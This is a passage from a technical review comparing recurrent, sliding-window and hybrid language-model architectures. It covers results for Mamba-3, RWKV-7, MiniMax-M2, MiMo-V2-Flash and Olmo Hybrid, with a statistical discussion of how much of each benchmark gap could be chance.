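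In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) compared models at 7 billion parameters, aiming to revive two older recurrent designs, the GRU and the LSTM. The updates in these designs are nonlinear in the state, so they normally have to run one token at a time, which makes training slow. The team treats all the steps of a text as one system of equations and solves it by repeated linear approximation. Each round can process the whole text in parallel, and three rounds were enough for their models.

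They trained their two designs, a Mamba-2 and a transformer on the same text collection, using a common rule for compute-optimal training to set the number of tokens. Mamba-2 had the lowest perplexity at 8.62, followed by the new designs at 9.16 and 9.19 and the transformer at 9.55. Mamba-2 also led on HellaSwag, with 69.8 against 63.0 for the transformer. The models are only approximately matched, because the team's recurrent models also include a short convolution and gates that the transformer lacks. All four models scored between 23 and 27 on MMLU, close to guessing, so these scores can't show whether the gap in answer format has gone away.

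Mamba-3, the successor to Mamba-2, also does well on standard tests. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, report that at 1.5 billion parameters its best version scored 2.2 points higher than a transformer on average, 1.9 higher than Mamba-2 and 1.8 higher than Gated DeltaNet. Each update can write the previous token's content along with the current one:

`h_t = α_t h_(t-1) + β_t B_(t-1) x_(t-1) + γ_t B_t x_t`

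Here h is the state, x is the input and B determines where in the state the input goes. With some learned constants added, this can replace the short convolution that was so important in Boesch and Wee's experiments. The best version also does more computation per update without enlarging the state, and it matches Mamba-2's perplexity with a state half the size. Models of equal size are not necessarily matched in other respects, and these results come from the model's own designers. Still, the other studies also found a lead over the transformer.

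### Released models, and the gap that remains

Released recurrent models have trained on far more text, but on different data from the models they are compared with, so none of the following comparisons is matched. In *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared their 2.9-billion-parameter model with the transformer Qwen2.5-3B. The two averaged almost the same on nine English benchmarks (71.5 and 71.4), although RWKV-7 had trained on 5.6 trillion tokens and Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion. RWKV-7 was again weaker on MMLU, scoring 55.0 against 65.7 for Qwen2.5 and 56.5 for Llama 3.2-3B, another transformer.

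The previous version, RWKV-6, scored only 28.3 on MMLU at a similar size after 2.5 trillion tokens. Peng and colleagues converted an RWKV-6 model to the RWKV-7 design and trained it on another 3.1 trillion tokens. The jump to 55.0 resembles Mamba-2's late improvement, but the design, the amount of training and the data all changed together, so the gain can't be attributed to any one of them. Transformers can also score low on MMLU. SmolLM2-360M scored 26.3 after 4 trillion tokens, and RWKV-7 with 0.4 billion parameters scored 26.1.

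Because models may have seen the test questions in training, Peng and colleagues also measured how well each model compressed text written after January 2025. RWKV-7 compressed new fiction to 10.5% of its original size and Qwen2.5-3B to 11.2%. For new Python code, the figures were 5.2% for RWKV-7 and 4.2% for Qwen2.5. Code repeats exact names over long distances, so weaker recall may be one reason RWKV-7 did worse on it. Another may be that Qwen2.5 trained on more code.

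Merrill and colleagues tested Falcon Mamba, a 7-billion-parameter recurrent model, alongside Olmo 3 7B. Both trained on about 6 trillion tokens.

| Test | Falcon Mamba | Olmo 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 81.9 | 77.7 |
| Jeopardy (trivia, no passage) | 67.1 | 60.3 |
| Natural Questions (no passage) | 35.1 | 32.5 |
| MMLU, science subjects | 52.0 | 59.7 |
| SQuAD (passage supplied) | 75.9 | 93.6 |
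| DROP (passage supplied) | 41.6 | 71.5 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 57.1 | 75.2 |
| RULER, 4K tokens | 68.2 | 94.9 |
| RULER, 32K tokens | 4.7 | 78.3 |

Falcon Mamba scores higher than Olmo 3 when it answers from what it learned in training, but much lower when it has to take the answer from the prompt. Different training data could explain the gap in arithmetic, and Olmo 3 had extra training on long texts, which helps at 32K tokens. But the 27-point gap on RULER at only 4K tokens is close to the 25-point gap between Mamba-2 and the transformer in Nvidia's matched comparison.

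The same table includes xLSTM 7B, a recurrent model trained on about 2 trillion tokens, but its scores look unreliable. It scored 61.1 on HellaSwag, below the 69.8 that Danieli and colleagues' Mamba-2 reached with a small fraction of the training. The evaluation may have been faulty, so xLSTM 7B's scores are poor evidence about recurrence.

Fully recurrent models of up to about 8 billion parameters therefore do as well or nearly as well as transformers on common sense, trivia and school science. On multiple-choice exams, they can trail by a lot early in training and later by only a point or two. They did not come close to transformers at retrieving one of many similar items from the prompt, even after training on 3.5 trillion tokens in Nvidia's study and 6 trillion for Falcon Mamba.

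## Limiting how far back attention can look

Fully recurrent models lose track of items at any distance once their state has to hold many similar ones. A sliding window keeps every recent item exactly and drops it at the window's edge, so the loss of capability should depend mainly on how far back the model has to look for a given task. Results from two large experiments with windowed hybrids seem to conflict. MiniMax found clear losses on long texts, whereas Xiaomi reported that its hybrid matched or beat full attention.

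### How information gets past the window

Text that has left the window can still reach a model indirectly, through the vectors of later tokens. With a window of 128 tokens, token 1,000 can read back to token 873 in the first layer. In the second layer, it reads what token 873 gathered from as far back as token 746. Each layer adds W − 1 tokens, where W is the window length. DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, therefore give the greatest possible reach of L layers as

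`L (W − 1)`

For 48 layers with windows of 128 tokens, this comes to 6,096 tokens.

The formula gives the longest path that information could take, but it doesn't measure how much of that information arrives. Because each layer adds its output to the vector it received (a residual connection), much of a token's vector still comes from the token itself. Attention also blends the information it brings in from one token with content from others. MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* argues that these two effects keep the useful reach at around one window length, however many layers the model has. *what i've been reading* (2025), a set of notes on the argument, puts this reach at about two windows if the residual connection carries 90% of the vector.

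"However many layers" seems too strong, because doubling the number of layers would double the average distance information travels. If each layer keeps 90% of a token's own vector and spreads the other 10% evenly over the window, information makes an average of 4.8 hops over 48 layers. Each hop covers about 64 tokens, for a total of about 305 tokens, or 2.4 windows. The estimate in the notes treats information as ten times weaker after each hop, but leaves out the many combinations of layers in which the hops can happen. The practical conclusion is still similar for a model of ordinary depth, since 305 tokens is only 5% of the theoretical reach.

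A trained attention head can do better than an even blend by putting nearly all its weight on one token and copying its content. But an exact detail survives only if a later token copies it before it leaves the window, and another token copies it again at each further hop. This copying usually has to happen before the question appears, and the vectors that carry the detail must also support predictions at their own positions. *CItruS* (2024) points out that information computed about a token in a particular layer may also disappear after a few window lengths, because information never moves down to a lower layer. A result that first appears in layer 40 of 48 has eight layers left, which can carry it at most 1,016 tokens.

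DeLise and Cromelin tested how much models can recall in practice from text they can no longer attend to. Five trained models read texts with only the latest 512 tokens in the KV cache, then were asked for a secret code from earlier in the text. They chose among four candidates, so guessing would score 25%. Just after the code's own entries became inaccessible, Meta's Muse Glimmer picked the right code in 98% of trials, Mistral 7B in 95% and Llama 3.1 8B in 79%. Eight tokens later, their scores were 96%, 89% and 56%, and two small Qwen2.5 models were near chance.

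In a harder version, at least 512 tokens of filler separated the code from the instruction that identified it, and the code had also left the cache. Muse Glimmer still averaged 62.9% and Mistral 39.9%, while the other three models stayed close to chance. Only Muse Glimmer and Mistral are designed with sliding windows, so training with windows may teach a model to pass information on. The five models also differ in size and training data, which could also explain the gap. Choosing among four codes takes only two bits, compared with 33 for a ten-digit number, so even the good scores don't show that exact details usually survive.

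### The MiniMax-M2 experiment

A hybrid depends less on this relay because its full-attention layers can read distant text directly. MiniMax tested such hybrids while designing M2, which has 229.9 billion parameters and uses 9.8 billion per token. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, the team added sliding windows to a model that already had full attention, then continued pretraining for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. They varied the ratio of windowed to full attention, the position-encoding settings, and whether windows applied to whole layers or only part of each layer. The paper doesn't specify the window length or which variant produced its results.

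The scores below were measured after continued pretraining. The two MTOB tests use the Kalamang grammar book and word list. BLEURT and ChrF measure how similar a translation is to a reference.

| Test | Full attention | Hybrid with windows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| HELMET, learning from examples | 75.8 | 72.7 |
| RULER common words, 32K tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
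| RULER common words, 128K tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| RULER multi-query needle, 32K tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER multi-query needle, 128K tokens | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| MTOB, Kalamang to English (BLEURT) | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| MTOB, English to Kalamang (ChrF) | 44.8 | 27.2 |

The windows did not measurably lower scores on MMLU and MATH, which have short inputs, or on the two RULER tasks at 32K tokens. Unless the window was nearly 32K tokens long, the remaining full-attention layers must have supplied the distant information. At 128K tokens they no longer did so reliably, and the common-words score fell by 18 points. Even if MiniMax used only 100 texts, the standard error of that difference would be at most 5.4 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

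The largest relative losses are on MTOB, where the BLEURT score falls by a quarter and the ChrF score by 39%. MTOB tests translation with a grammar book, which is closer to real work than counting words in a synthetic list, so the loss is less likely to be a quirk of the test.

MiniMax then fine-tuned both models on examples of good answers and tested them again. The last seven rows are agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools such as a command line or a web browser.

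| Test | Full attention | Hybrid with windows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) | 38.9 | 39.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.3 | 72.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 80.5 | 80.1 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 23.1 | 27.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 26.7 | 23.8 |
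| BrowseComp-zh (web research in Chinese) | 32.8 | 28.7 |
| GAIA-103 (general assistant tasks) | 53.4 | 51.5 |
| XBench-ds (web research) | 58.0 | 63.0 |
| τ²-Bench retail (customer service) | 62.3 | 67.5 |
| τ²-Bench telecom (customer service) | 32.5 | 21.0 |

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* concludes that windowed variants did significantly worse on tasks longer than 32K tokens, including agent tasks, while differences on shorter tasks were small and mixed. The table doesn't show which tasks exceeded 32K tokens or give margins of error.

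### How much of the agent gap could be chance

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks. If each model attempts every task once, the standard error of the difference between their success rates p₁ and p₂ is about

`√(p₁(1 − p₁)/500 + p₂(1 − p₂)/500)`

With rates of 0.547 and 0.502, this gives 3.2 percentage points. The 4.5-point gap is 1.4 times as large, and two equally good models would differ by at least 4.5 points about 15% of the time.

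Both models worked on the same tasks, though, so comparing them task by task would probably give a smaller error. For example, if one model succeeded and the other failed on 20% of the tasks, the standard error would be 2.0 points, and the gap would be fairly good evidence of a real difference. The table doesn't include the individual task results needed for that comparison. A single run on 500 tasks can't produce a score of 54.7%, because scores would move in steps of 0.2 points, so MiniMax may have averaged several runs. That would reduce the error further.

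The GAIA-103 scores of 53.4% and 51.5% correspond to 55 and 53 solved tasks out of 103. The same formula gives a standard error of 7.0 points, so this difference of two tasks is no evidence either way. Full attention led on five of the seven agent tests, but two equal models would split seven independent tests at least that unevenly about 45% of the time. The agent results are compatible with a moderate loss of capability or none. The evidence for a loss comes mainly from the 128K and MTOB scores.

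### Attention sinks

Xiaomi got a different result with a hybrid whose windows were only 128 tokens long. The hybrid relies on attention sinks, which solve a problem that softmax causes in windowed layers.

Softmax weights always sum to one, so an attention head must assign all its weight even when no token is relevant. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues, 2026) explains that transformers learn to put this unneeded weight on the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens are. For example, if the first token has a score of 8 and 128 recent tokens each have a score of 0, softmax exponentiates these scores to about 2,981 for the first token and a total of 128 for the recent ones, which together get 4% of the weight. Once the window slides past the first token, the recent tokens get 100%, and the head adds a strong, irrelevant signal to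 the current token's vector. Performance collapses if the model wasn't trained for this.

One remedy is to keep the first few tokens, usually four, in the cache permanently alongside the window. OpenAI's gpt-oss models instead give each head a learned number, and MiMo-V2-Flash, Xiaomi's model, does the same. The number takes part in the softmax as if it were the score of an extra token:

`weight on token j = exp(a_j) / (exp(sink) + sum over all visible tokens i of exp(a_i))`

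Here a_j is the score of token j. The extra token has no value vector, so attention weight on it adds nothing to the output. If the learned number is 8, the head can keep its output close to zero at any point in the text, even without access to the beginning.

The learned number doesn't fully replace the first token as an attention sink. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) found that gpt-oss-20b still puts a lot of attention weight on the first token, particularly in its middle layers. The weight rises and falls from layer to layer, perhaps because only the full-attention layers can attend to that token, while the windowed layers can't reach it. The paper suggests that the model still needs the first token to provide a constant signal, which the learned number can't do because it has no value vector.

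### MiMo-V2-Flash

MiMo-V2-Flash has 309 billion parameters, with 39 layers that use 128-token windows and 9 that use full attention. Xiaomi tested the design beforehand on models with 32 billion parameters. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), these models trained on 250 billion tokens in texts of 8,192 tokens. They then trained on another 40 billion tokens in texts of 32,768, followed by fine-tuning. The windows were there from the start. These are the scores on general tests, before the extension to longer texts:

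| Model | MMLU | BBH | TriviaQA | GSM8K | MATH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full attention | 57.3 | 54.7 | 53.2 | 34.2 | 9.5 |
| 128-token windows, no sink | 54.9 | 52.4 | 52.8 | 36.9 | 8.9 |
| 128-token windows, sink | 58.3 | 56.1 | 53.7 | 36.9 | 10.3 |
| 512-token windows, sink | 58.3 | 54.9 | 54.9 | 37.9 | 10.0 |

Without a sink, the hybrid scored lower than full attention on four of the five tests, including by 2.4 points on MMLU, but with a sink it scored higher on all five. The report describes no full-attention model with a learned sink, so part of the lead could come from the sink rather than the windows. A learned sink would probably help full attention less, because a full-attention head can always use the first token as a sink.

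The next tests used longer texts. GSM-Infinite embeds arithmetic problems in the text, NoLiMa requires finding facts that share few words with the question, and MRCR requires finding one particular passage among similar ones in a long conversation.

| Model | GSM-Infinite | NoLiMa | RULER, 32K tokens | MRCR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full attention | 12.3 | 49.7 | 89.4 | 32.5 |
| 128-token windows, sink | 17.3 | 51.2 | 89.4 | 34.4 |
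| 512-token windows, sink | 17.2 | 38.5 | 84.7 | 19.6 |

The hybrid with 128-token windows matched or beat full attention on all four. After fine-tuning for reasoning, it averaged 46.3 on competition mathematics, programming and GPQA-Diamond, against 42.4 for full attention. Its largest lead was 6.4 points on GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 questions. With one attempt per question, the standard error of that difference is about 5 points, so the lead could be chance, and so could MiniMax's gap of 2.6 points in the opposite direction on the same test.

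Xiaomi hypothesizes that when windows are very short, the windowed layers handle only local text, so the full-attention layers have to learn everything that depends on distance. With a 512-token window, the windowed layers can handle some longer-range dependencies, which may leave the full-attention layers less well trained for them. This fits other evidence that large windows delay the learning of retrieval. But the 512-token model did as well as the 128-token one on GSM-Infinite, and the scores seem to come from one training run per design. Xiaomi also warns that the results may depend on model size, data and training procedure.

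### Why the two studies came out differently

| | MiniMax-M2 experiment | MiMo-V2-Flash experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model size | 230 billion parameters, 9.8 billion used per token | 32 billion parameters, all used |
| When windows came in | After pretraining with full attention | At the start of training |
| Window length | Not given | 128 or 512 tokens |
| Windowed layers per full-attention layer | Several ratios, not given | About 5 in the released model |
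| Sinks | Sink tokens in some variants | One learned number per head |
| Longest text in a matched comparison | 128K tokens | 32K tokens |

Neither study found a loss on RULER with its main hybrid at 32K tokens, the longest length that both tested. MiniMax's large losses came at 128K tokens and on MTOB, and Xiaomi ran no matched comparison at such lengths. The released MiMo-V2-Flash retrieved items with nearly 100% success at lengths from 32K to 256K tokens, so a hybrid with very short windows can reach distant text. But there is no full-attention version of the same model to compare it with, so this result doesn't show whether the short windows lower its scores on harder tasks, such as translating from a grammar book.

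The timing of the restriction probably matters too, because continued training could hardly change the attention patterns that MiniMax's model had formed early. Sun, writing for MiniMax, suggests finding the heads that retrieve distant text and keeping them at full attention, but says that finding all of them is nearly impossible. Xiaomi's full-attention layers could learn from the start of training to retrieve distant text.

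Training with windows from the start doesn't guarantee a good result. *Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025) compared a full-attention transformer with one that had windows in some layers. The windowed model did better on short tasks but worse on RULER. Xiaomi's model with a 512-token window also lost 4.7 points on RULER, even though it had an attention sink and was trained with windows throughout.

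Sinks are a less likely explanation for the disagreement. Sun says that MiniMax's problem was unrelated to them, and *The MiniMax-M2 Series* lists sink tokens among the variants MiniMax tried. But the experiments predate the release of gpt-oss, and the paper doesn't mention learned sinks. Sink tokens prevent the same collapse as learned sinks, but results with them don't show how a model trained with a learned sink from the start would have done.

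The models also differed greatly in ability. MiniMax's full-attention model scored 60.3 on MATH and Xiaomi's scored 9.5, so a drop in performance on difficult tasks would be harder to detect in Xiaomi's comparison.

### Window length and the share of full attention

Using 128-token windows instead of 512-token ones saves little memory. In MiMo-V2-Flash, at 32K tokens, the nine full-attention layers together store about 378 million numbers in the KV cache, and the 39 windowed layers about 13 million. Lengthening the windows from 128 to 512 tokens would enlarge the whole cache by only about 10%, so the choice of length depends mostly on how it affects learning.

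Other studies also support short windows, but not very short ones. *Short window attention enables long-term memorization* (2025) trained hybrids of sliding windows and recurrent layers and found that longer windows hurt performance on long texts. With a long window, the model could solve more of its training examples without using the recurrent layers' memory. Randomly switching between windows of 128 and 2,048 tokens during training improved results on both short and long texts. The conference version found that windows should also be short in hybrids with full attention, but that very short windows hurt performance even on short tasks.

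The best window length may change during training. Liu, He and Qiu (2026), in *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, trained small hybrid models on 4,000-token texts, with three windowed layers for each full-attention layer. Models with shorter windows then did better when tested on longer texts. But after further training on 32,000-token texts, models that kept their 128-token windows improved mostly at predicting tokens early in a text. The parameters of the windowed layers changed much more than those of the full-attention layers, even though the window length stayed the same.

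Lengthening the windows at this second stage helped, and 2,048 tokens worked best for models with 376 million and 776 million parameters. This seems to contradict Xiaomi's result, in which a 128-token window beat a 512-token one after training on longer texts. But Xiaomi's 512-token model had long windows from the start, whereas Liu and colleagues lengthened them only after the full-attention layers had learned to work with short ones. Long windows doing harm mainly early in training would explain both results. The second stage used only 5 billion tokens, so it is unclear whether a large model trained for much longer would also benefit.

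Google's Gemma models have moved towards shorter windows and fewer full-attention layers. *Gemma 2* (2024) alternated 4,096-token windows with full attention, while Gemma 3 uses five layers with 1,024-token windows for each full-attention layer. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) found that perplexity hardly changed even with seven windowed layers for each full-attention layer. In separate tests with 2-billion-parameter models, considerably shorter windows did not raise perplexity. At 32K tokens, the KV cache added 60% to a model's memory use with full attention in every layer, but less than 15% with 1,024-token windows in three of every four layers.

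Gemma's perplexity tests show that most ordinary text needs little full attention. But because perplexity barely changes when a model fails to recall something, the tests don't show how well designs with less full attention handle a task like MTOB.

The position of the full-attention layers also matters. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter hybrids with 512-token windows and found that spreading the full-attention layers through the middle of the model worked better than putting them all at the beginning or end. Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *NLL-Guided Full-Attention Layer Selection for Training-Free Sliding-Window Adaptation*, measured each layer's importance by switching only that layer of a trained 4-billion-parameter model to a window and recording how much worse the model predicted the correct answers to questions about long texts. Keeping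 full attention only in the most important quarter of the layers gave 64.6% accuracy on LongMemEval, a test of memory for long conversations, nearly as much as the 65.0% from keeping it in half the layers at regular intervals. A ratio such as five to one is therefore only a rough guide to how much a hybrid will lose.

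## Mixing recurrent layers with full attention

A hybrid can also use recurrent layers instead of sliding-window layers for most of its layers, so that these have no fixed cut-off distance. In Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter hybrid, four full-attention layers restored most of the recall that a fully recurrent model lacks. Later studies examined how many full-attention layers a model needs, and whether the recurrent layers help it remember distant text at all.

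### How the share of full attention affects recall

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, trained hybrids with 3, 6, 12 or 24 recurrent layers for each full-attention layer, as well as models with no full attention. They used six recurrent designs and two model sizes, training the 340-million-parameter models on 20 billion tokens and the 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion.

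Two of the designs are DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet. Of the others, HGRN keeps a single vector instead of a matrix. RetNet keeps a matrix but fades it at a fixed rate, whatever the current token is. GLA computes a separate decay for each column of the matrix from the current token. HGRN-2 does this too, but the same numbers also control how strongly it writes:

`S_t = S_(t-1) Diag(α_t) + v_t (1 − α_t)^T`

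Diag(α_t) multiplies each column of the matrix by a separate number between 0 and 1. A column that keeps 99% of its old content adds only 1% of the new value.

The table gives RULER scores, from 0 to 1, for the models with 1.3 billion parameters. The last column averages scores on tests with short inputs, such as HellaSwag and PIQA, over all six designs and both sizes.

| Recurrent layers per full-attention layer | DeltaNet | Gated DeltaNet | GLA | HGRN-2 | Short tests |
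| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No full attention | 0.320 | 0.356 | 0.144 | 0.203 | 0.472 |
| 24 | 0.417 | 0.341 | 0.293 | 0.303 | 0.476 |
| 12 | 0.352 | 0.352 | 0.288 | 0.368 | 0.478 |
| 6 | 0.371 | 0.425 | 0.330 | 0.434 | 0.480 |
| 3 | 0.426 | 0.436 | 0.332 | 0.395 | 0.479 |

Scores on short tests hardly depend on the ratio of recurrent to full-attention layers, while recall generally improves with more full attention. The study's transformer scored 0.423 on RULER. Wang and colleagues conclude that most designs approach or exceed this score with three recurrent layers per full-attention layer, but only three of the six designs reached it at any ratio. DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet exceed it at three to one, HGRN-2 exceeds it only at six to one, and GLA never does. The paper leaves RetNet and HGRN out of its recall table because their results were insignificant.

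Average recall over the four designs in the table rises from 0.338 with 24 recurrent layers to 0.397 with three, well short of the near doubling reported in the paper's summary. Adding the first few full-attention layers has a larger effect, raising the average from 0.256 to 0.338. DeltaNet does better with 24 recurrent layers than with 12 or 6, which suggests that recall varies by several hundredths between single training runs.

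The transformer's score is in doubt. Averaging the paper's RULER subtask results, weighted by the number of tasks of each type, reproduces the reported averages for the hybrids but gives 0.390 for the transformer instead of the reported 0.423. If the lower figure is right, the DeltaNet hybrid with 24 recurrent layers was already ahead of the transformer.

A Gated DeltaNet hybrid with three recurrent layers per full-attention layer had a slightly higher average score than the transformer, largely because it did better on the easiest kind of retrieval, finding a single needle (0.875 against 0.559). It did worse at telling several needles apart (0.293 against 0.332) and at answering questions about passages (0.300 against 0.412).

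The recurrent layer that works best alone may not be the best one for a hybrid. Among the smaller models, pure Gated DeltaNet scored highest of the fully recurrent designs on short tests, at 0.442, but a hybrid with HGRN-2 scored 0.456, compared with 0.444 for the transformer. Among the larger models, hybrids with either layer scored 0.565, compared with 0.548 for the transformer.

Merrill and colleagues also varied the ratio before they chose the design of Olmo Hybrid. The table gives loss in bits per byte, as in their comparison of fully recurrent models:

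| Model | 60 million parameters | 370 million | 760 million | 1 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 1.155 | 0.839 | 0.747 | 0.682 |
| Gated DeltaNet, 1 per full-attention layer | 1.093 | 0.804 | 0.724 | 0.674 |
| Gated DeltaNet, 3 per full-attention layer | 1.077 | 0.799 | 0.717 | 0.669 |
| Gated DeltaNet, 7 per full-attention layer | 1.082 | 0.803 | 0.721 | 0.675 |
| Mamba-2, 3 per full-attention layer | 1.130 | 0.828 | 0.732 | 0.698 |

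At 1 billion parameters, the averages for the three Gated DeltaNet ratios differ by at most 0.006, about what one would expect from small differences in parameter count. The choice of recurrent layer matters more: replacing Gated DeltaNet with Mamba-2 worsens the average by 0.029, which puts the hybrid behind the transformer. Concentrating the full-attention layers in the middle of the model instead of spacing them evenly changes the average by only 0.003. These averages are weak evidence about recall.

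### What Olmo Hybrid gained over Olmo 3

Merrill and colleagues trained Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model, on about 6 trillion tokens, using three Gated DeltaNet layers for each full-attention layer. It reached Olmo 3's final MMLU score with 49% fewer training tokens, and Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% fewer.

These are base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. "Final" in the table means after further training on selected data and on longer texts.

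| Test group | Olmo 3, after pretraining | Olmo Hybrid, after pretraining | Olmo 3, final | Olmo Hybrid, final |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 54.6 | 55.1 |
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 30.9 | 32.4 |
| Science, multiple choice | 64.0 | 67.4 | 66.2 | 70.0 |
| Other subjects, multiple choice | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 80.4 |
| General questions, free answer | 68.5 | 66.8 | 72.5 | 72.9 |

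After pretraining, the hybrid led in three groups and trailed in two. By the end it led in all five, though by less than a point in mathematics and general questions.

The training runs were similar but not identical. Olmo Hybrid used a different learning-rate schedule and a data mix that Merrill and colleagues describe as improved, taken from the larger, 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. Its later training also followed the larger model's recipe, including merging two separately trained versions. In early trials with the original data, the hybrid showed similar trends, but only near the beginning of training. The improved data may therefore account for part of the 49%.

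The small models in the ratio experiments provide a cleaner estimate, because they all trained on the same data. Merrill and colleagues fitted the loss of each architecture as

`L(N, D) = E + A / N^0.22 + B / D^0.22`

where E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The constant B, which determines how much data a model needs, is 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. If everything else were equal, the transformer would need (94.9 / 83.7)^(1/0.22) = 1.77 times as many tokens.

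A more flexible fit, which lets the exponents differ between architectures, projects that the hybrid needs 40% fewer tokens at 7 billion parameters (a factor of 1.68). This falls between the two savings seen in the full-size runs. The fit becomes less certain when extended to larger runs. At 10^22 arithmetic operations, it projects that the hybrid's loss is 0.042 lower, with a confidence interval from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher.

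The cause of this efficiency is unclear. Merrill and colleagues suggest that it comes from the recurrent layers' ability to track changes. But hybrids without the modification thought to strengthen this ability had almost the same loss, and neither Kimi Linear nor Qwen3.5 uses the modification. Olmo Hybrid also had fewer spikes in its gradients, the signals used to adjust the parameters during training, so steadier training may have contributed.

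### What the long-text results compare

Olmo Hybrid's lead is largest on long texts. YaRN and DroPE prepare a model for texts longer than those it first trained on. Both change the rotary position encoding, which makes the match between a query and a key depend on the distance between their tokens. YaRN stretches this encoding to cover longer distances, and DroPE removes it.

| Model and extension method | RULER, 4K tokens | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
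| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3, YaRN | 95.8 | 89.3 | 83.2 | 78.9 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, YaRN | 92.8 | 91.3 | 90.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, DroPE | 92.2 | 89.8 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 85.0 |

The paper highlights a gain of 14.1 points at 64K tokens, but this compares Olmo Hybrid using DroPE with Olmo 3 using YaRN. When both models use YaRN, the gain is 6.0 points. The other 8.1 points come from switching Olmo Hybrid from YaRN to DroPE. Without a DroPE version of Olmo 3, we can't tell whether it would have gained as much from the same switch.

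Three quarters of Olmo 3's layers already had 4,096-token attention windows, and Merrill and colleagues replaced those layers with Gated DeltaNet. The comparison therefore shows that Gated DeltaNet can work better alongside full attention than these windows do. It doesn't measure what a model loses when full attention is removed from most of its layers.

The 4K column comes closest to measuring this. A text of 4,096 tokens fits entirely into Olmo 3's windows, so every layer can attend to all of it, as under full attention. At this length the hybrid trails by 3.0 points, and in another evaluation in the same paper it trails by 2.2 (92.7 against 94.9). Tests with short passages, which also fit into the windows, gave mixed results. The hybrid scored 1.5 points lower on SQuAD and 5.4 lower on CoQA, a test of conversations about a passage, but 1.4 higher on DROP. A small loss of recall on short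 texts is plausible, but Olmo 3 had trained with windows on longer texts, so even on short texts its windowed layers may not work as well as layers that always had full attention.

### Long reasoning after further training

Merrill and colleagues also trained both models to answer users, largely with the recipe and data made for Olmo 3. They trained first on examples of long reasoning, then on examples of direct answers, and finally on pairs of better and worse answers (preference training).

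| Stage | Model | MMLU | BBH | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long reasoning | Olmo 3 | 74.9 | 84.1 | 69.6 | 57.6 |
| Long reasoning | Olmo Hybrid | 80.5 | 84.6 | 66.2 | 55.2 |
| Direct answers | Olmo 3 | 67.1 | 51.0 | 6.7 | 7.2 |
| Direct answers | Olmo Hybrid | 71.9 | 47.3 | 6.7 | 8.8 |
| Preferences | Olmo 3 | 69.1 | 69.3 | 23.5 | 20.4 |
| Preferences | Olmo Hybrid | 73.6 | 57.3 | 10.1 | 10.2 |

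The hybrid kept its lead on MMLU, which mainly tests knowledge. On AIME, a mathematics competition that calls for long solutions, it trailed Olmo 3 by 2 to 3 points after the reasoning stage and by 10 to 13 points at the end. The two models had scored about the same on AIME just before preference training, the last stage, so the large gap arose because that stage helped Olmo 3 much more.

This could be a loss of capability that appears only when a model has to use many of its own earlier steps. MiniMax had reported that its own recurrent hybrid was weak at multi-step reasoning. But Merrill and colleagues offer other explanations. The training examples suited Olmo 3 and may suit the hybrid less well. The results also depended on the software that ran the model. The hybrid's scores dropped sharply with a common optimisation switched on, and storing the recurrent state in 32-bit numbers largely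 restored them. Repeated rounding of the state probably contributed to the drop, since each update starts from the rounded result of the previous one. The reported scores come from runs with the optimisation switched off, so this fault doesn't explain the gap, but other numerical problems may remain.

### Which layers retrieve distant text

Merrill and colleagues attribute Olmo Hybrid's gains on long texts to its recurrent layers. A few months later, Qiao and colleagues published experiments suggesting that the full-attention layers do most of the retrieval. They compared a full-attention model with six hybrids, in which every second layer used full attention. The other layers in each hybrid were all of one type, either attention limited to a window of 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens, Lightning Attention, Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet. They trained all the models on texts of 16,000 tokens, using between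 100 and 1,000 training tokens per parameter.

Average loss hardly differed between the models, but LongPPL did. With little training, the hybrids' LongPPL scores were far apart, and the hybrid with 2,048-token windows did worst. With more training, the gaps shrank until all the hybrids were close to the full-attention model. The type of recurrent or windowed layer seems to affect how soon a hybrid learns to use distant text more than how well it eventually uses it.

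The researchers limited one type of layer at a time in the trained hybrids to recent text, and only limiting the full-attention layers did much harm. A recurrent layer has no separate entries to hide, so they repeatedly reset its state to zero and rebuilt it from the preceding 2,049 to 3,072 tokens.

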